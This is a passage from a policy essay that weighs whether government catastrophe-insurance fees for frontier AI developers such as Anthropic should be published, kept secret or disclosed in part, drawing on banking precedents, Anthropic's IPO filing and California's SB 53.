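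Business customers can change suppliers faster than most bank borrowers can. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to the quality of its models relative to rivals'. Revenue still rose by almost half in three months, so customers who preferred another model did not cause anything close to a collapse. Managers at a cautious buyer, such as a bank or a hospital, might drop a developer with a high fee because they would have to defend the choice if something went wrong. But the fee would measure the risk of catastrophe, and a hospital has more reason to care how often a model gets a dose wrong. A developer could be good at preventing only one of these problems.

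Losing a few large accounts could hurt Anthropic. The company told investors that it expects to depend on a limited number of customers for the foreseeable future, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Cloud companies would have mixed motives. Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing power, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that major cloud providers also sell competing models. A cloud company's sales staff could cite a high fee for Anthropic to steer customers toward its own model. But Amazon and Google each owned shares in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the price of its November offering, so serious trouble at Anthropic would cost them far more than a few sales.

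Private insurers would probably use a published fee more than anyone else. CSIS considers their lack of information about customers' AI systems the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI, and a fee set by a government that had inspected the developers would give them a starting point. But they might all rely on the same number. If the government overrated one developer's risk, every insurer might raise prices for that developer's customers at once, and nobody would do the independent risk assessment that could expose the mistake.

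If a developer had paid twice the average rate, an injured person's lawyer could argue in court that it knew its model was dangerous and released it anyway. The developer could answer that the government had examined the risk and agreed to insure it. The fee would matter less under the law Trout prefers, which would make developers pay for catastrophes whether or not they had been careless. Congress could also bar the fee as evidence. CSIS wants similar protection for reports of AI incidents, shielding them from lawsuits and Freedom of Information Act requests.

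Without such protection, insurance could discourage people from admitting problems. David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer might in some circumstances deny cover to a company's directors because of a safety issue that staff had reported internally. He saw this as a way to help enforce a voluntary agreement on safety controls, but it would also give directors a reason to prefer that staff not report such issues.

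A rival with a low fee would want to advertise it, but might hesitate to start a panic because a frightened public may not distinguish between developers. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could harm the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. When supervisors published an order against Bank of Boston, investors punished mainly the banks with similar loans. AI developers use similar methods, so investors might find it harder to tell which were unaffected.

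Foreign governments could use an American developer's insurance fee to justify a ban or to demand extra safeguards. In March 2026, China's ministries named AI a priority for specialized insurance, as part of a plan to speed up the use of new technology. A Chinese developer with state-supported insurance and no published risk rate could look safer to these governments than an American one with a high rate, even if nobody had inspected the Chinese developer as thoroughly.

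### What could replace a run

AI developers have no depositors, and their shareholders sell to other investors, which takes no money out of the company. A falling share price would still make it more expensive to raise money and harder to pay staff in shares.

AI developers also face a slower danger, because their revenue can fall faster than their costs. Customers mostly pay for what they use, so they can cut back quickly, while a developer commits to paying for data centers years ahead. A hypothetical developer has revenue of $68 billion a year and fixed costs of $60 billion. If customers who provide a quarter of the revenue leave, revenue falls to $51 billion and an $8 billion profit becomes a $9 billion loss. The developer might then spend less on its next model, and a weaker model would drive away more customers.

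Anthropic could survive that for a long time. At the end of September 2026, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments fell due within 12 months. With no revenue and no other costs, it could keep paying at that rate for almost 23 months. It then raised another $107.3 billion when it listed its shares.

The longer-term position is less secure, because Anthropic's commitments total about $895 billion. A developer with large commitments and less cash would depend on lenders to renew its loans. Each lender might refuse because it expected the others to refuse, as in a bank run. A high published fee could trigger these refusals if lenders were already nervous.

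Contracts tied to the fee could make the danger worse. A loan agreement might require immediate repayment if the developer's rate rose above twice the average, or a customer might reserve the right to cancel. A small change in an official estimate would then have a large, sudden effect. A government that published AI fees could forbid contracts that depend on them, much as the OCC has proposed for bank mergers, but it could not stop lenders from acting on the fee when deciding whether to renew a loan.

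### Lobbying, favoritism and softer ratings

The developer in the example would save $200 million a year if the government charged everyone the same rate. If the other four used equal amounts of computing power, each would pay $50 million more. All five therefore have enough at stake to hire lobbyists, and the four safer ones would have reason to defend the different rates. Safer banks had less reason to do this because the cost of a discount for risky banks was spread over thousands of others. But all five AI developers would benefit if the total they paid were smaller, so they might agree to lobby for that instead.

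Accusations of favoritism would be hard to avoid. Anthropic warned investors that its political positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement and unfavorable treatment in government purchasing, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico's coverage. After the Pentagon's ban, many people would suspect retaliation if the government charged Anthropic double, or a favor if it charged little to a company whose owner supported the president. Secret fees would make both retaliation and favors easier, because nobody could compare how the developers were treated.

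Publication could also make officials too lenient, because executives would fight a worse category far harder than a higher fee. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If a worse official category lowered its share price by 1 percent, shareholders would lose $15 billion, more than 37 times the $400 million fee. Officials who knew the category early could also profit by trading the shares, so the government would need to restrict their investments and publish all the fees at the same time.

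The best evidence from banking points the other way, since supervisors issued more enforcement orders once they had to publish them. But most of the banks they supervised were little known outside their own region. An agency rating an AI developer would face a company worth more than most countries produce in a year, and the rest of the government might be using that company's products. The agency's officials would probably need fixed terms and a budget that the developers and the White House could not easily cut.

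### The case for publishing

Most people at risk from an AI catastrophe are not customers of the developer that would cause it. They can't read its contracts, test its unreleased models or take their business elsewhere. They also finance the insurance as taxpayers if the government promises to pay for the damage. They have a strong claim to know which companies the government considers most likely to harm them and whether those companies are paying enough for their insurance.

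Openly different fees would give customers a comparison by someone who has looked inside several developers, which they can't easily get now. Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risks, including catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors bought the shares anyway, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day. They may have thought the reward justified the risk, but the list also gave them little help in deciding whether Anthropic is safer than OpenAI. Comparable fees would make that easier to judge.

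Publicity could also do more for safety than the fee itself. The developer in the example would save $200 million a year by bringing its rate down to the average. That is 0.3 percent of its $68 billion revenue, which may not persuade managers to delay a model. If a high published rate led customers to move 2 percent of their spending to safer rivals, the developer would lose about $1.4 billion of revenue, nearly seven times the saving. A government that kept the fee secret would have to charge much more to create the same incentive.

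This extra incentive works only if the rate measures safety well. Otherwise a developer would earn the same reward for training its model to pass the government's tests without making it safer. Outsiders are more likely to notice such gaming if rates are public, because they can compare a developer's rate with its record. Suppose the developer with the lowest rate reports three serious incidents in a year and the one with the highest rate reports none. This would not prove the rates wrong, but researchers could ask the government to explain the mismatch, which they would not see if the rates were secret.

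A developer could also use public fees to defend itself. If it paid twice the rate of a rival with similar test results, it could show the public that officials had treated it unfairly. If fees were secret, it might not know what its rivals paid. Anthropic was able to challenge the Pentagon's ban in court partly because officials had announced the ban publicly and left a record of their reasons.

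Finally, even if rates are kept secret, outsiders will judge developers from rumors, leaked messages, published incidents and campaigners' grades, as they already do. An accurate official rate would be a better guide than these for some developers, including any with an undeserved reputation for recklessness.

### Five ways to handle the fees

A government would have several choices between secrecy and full publication. The reactions in this table are inferences too.

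| Design | What outsiders would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish only the formula | How safety and size affect fees in general | Nobody can check officials' judgment of one developer |
| Publish broad bands | Roughly how each developer compares | A small change can move a developer into a worse band |
| Publish fees after a delay | Each developer's past rate | Customers learn about dangers late |
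| Keep fees secret but show them to legislators | Whether legislators are satisfied | Leaks, and partisan use of the figures |
| Publish every fee at once | Each developer's current rate | The greatest risk of stigma and political pressure |

Publishing only the formula would suit a program that relied on public facts such as the size of a model. It would reveal least where an expert survey or a secret inspection had the most effect on the fee. The FDIC does this for banks, and an outsider can sometimes use the formula to work out a bank's secret rating if the bank also reports what it paid.

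Bands would hide small differences, which are probably unreliable anyway. Suppose the top band begins at 1.5 times the average. Developers at 1.49 and 1.51 would look very different, although officials could hardly tell them apart. Developers at 1.6 and 5 times the average would look the same. With five developers, the top band might contain only one. The government could make the cutoff matter less by publishing a range for each developer, such as 1.3 to 1.9, which would also show how uncertain the estimate was.

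Publishing fees after a delay might work better for AI than for banks. Leading developers replace their best models within months, so a fee published a year late would usually concern a model that customers had stopped using. It would still show how careful the company had been, and it would let outsiders check the officials' work. The Federal Reserve waits two years before naming discount window borrowers, which is long enough for a developer to train several generations of models. But the delay would achieve little if the company's quarterly accounts had already revealed the fee.

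A 1976 agreement that gave Congress's auditors access to bank examination reports is a precedent for showing secret fees to legislators. Auditors could check whether officials treated similar developers alike and publish their general findings, but they could not tell a hospital which model to buy. This design would therefore protect the public from biased officials better than it would protect customers from dangerous products.

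Full publication is the simplest option to administer but the hardest to reverse. Its risks would be smaller if the government published every developer's rate on a fixed date, gave a short reason for each and let developers correct factual errors beforehand. Bank supervisors already publish enforcement orders in a somewhat similar way, and these have not caused runs. In such a small industry, a fee that isn't published is likely to leak, without rivals' rates or the reasons for it. The harm from publication should therefore be compared with the harm from a leak, not with perfect secrecy.

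### Existing rules on AI risk reports

Lawmakers have already divided information about AI risks into public and confidential parts. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send a state office summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents. The law exempts those summaries and incident reports from public records requests. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, and from 2027 the office must publish a yearly account that does not identify the developers.

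The EU AI Act similarly requires developers of the most powerful models to assess the risks and report serious incidents to officials, who must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Neither law deals with insurance fees. A fee based on the confidential reports could still reveal some of their contents. If a developer reported a serious incident in May and its published rate jumped in June, readers could guess that something had happened. Changing all the rates once a year would make the guess harder.

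The same problem would arise with private insurers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (May 2026) recommends that European regulators align the evidence they require for high-risk AI systems with the evidence insurers use, so that companies don't have to prepare it twice. The point about cost is sensible, but premiums would then reflect documents that the public can't see.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would create another set of reports. According to Business Today, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess frontier developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Only a federal judge could then suspend the model, and only if it threatened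 to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or severely injure more than 50 people.

The bill would require developers to publish reports on new models, but it would also override state rules on public risk disclosures and incident reports. Business Today's account does not make clear whether the public could read the evaluators' own reports. If those reports were confidential and a public insurer based its fees on them, the fees might be the only public sign of what the evaluators thought.

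An insurer could also act on much weaker evidence than a judge would need. Suppose evaluators raised their estimate of the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected annual loss would rise from $1 million to $10 million, and the insurer could increase the fee. A judge might reasonably decide that a 1 in 1,000 danger was not imminent. Customers who saw the increase would learn that officials had become more worried about a model that was still legal to sell.
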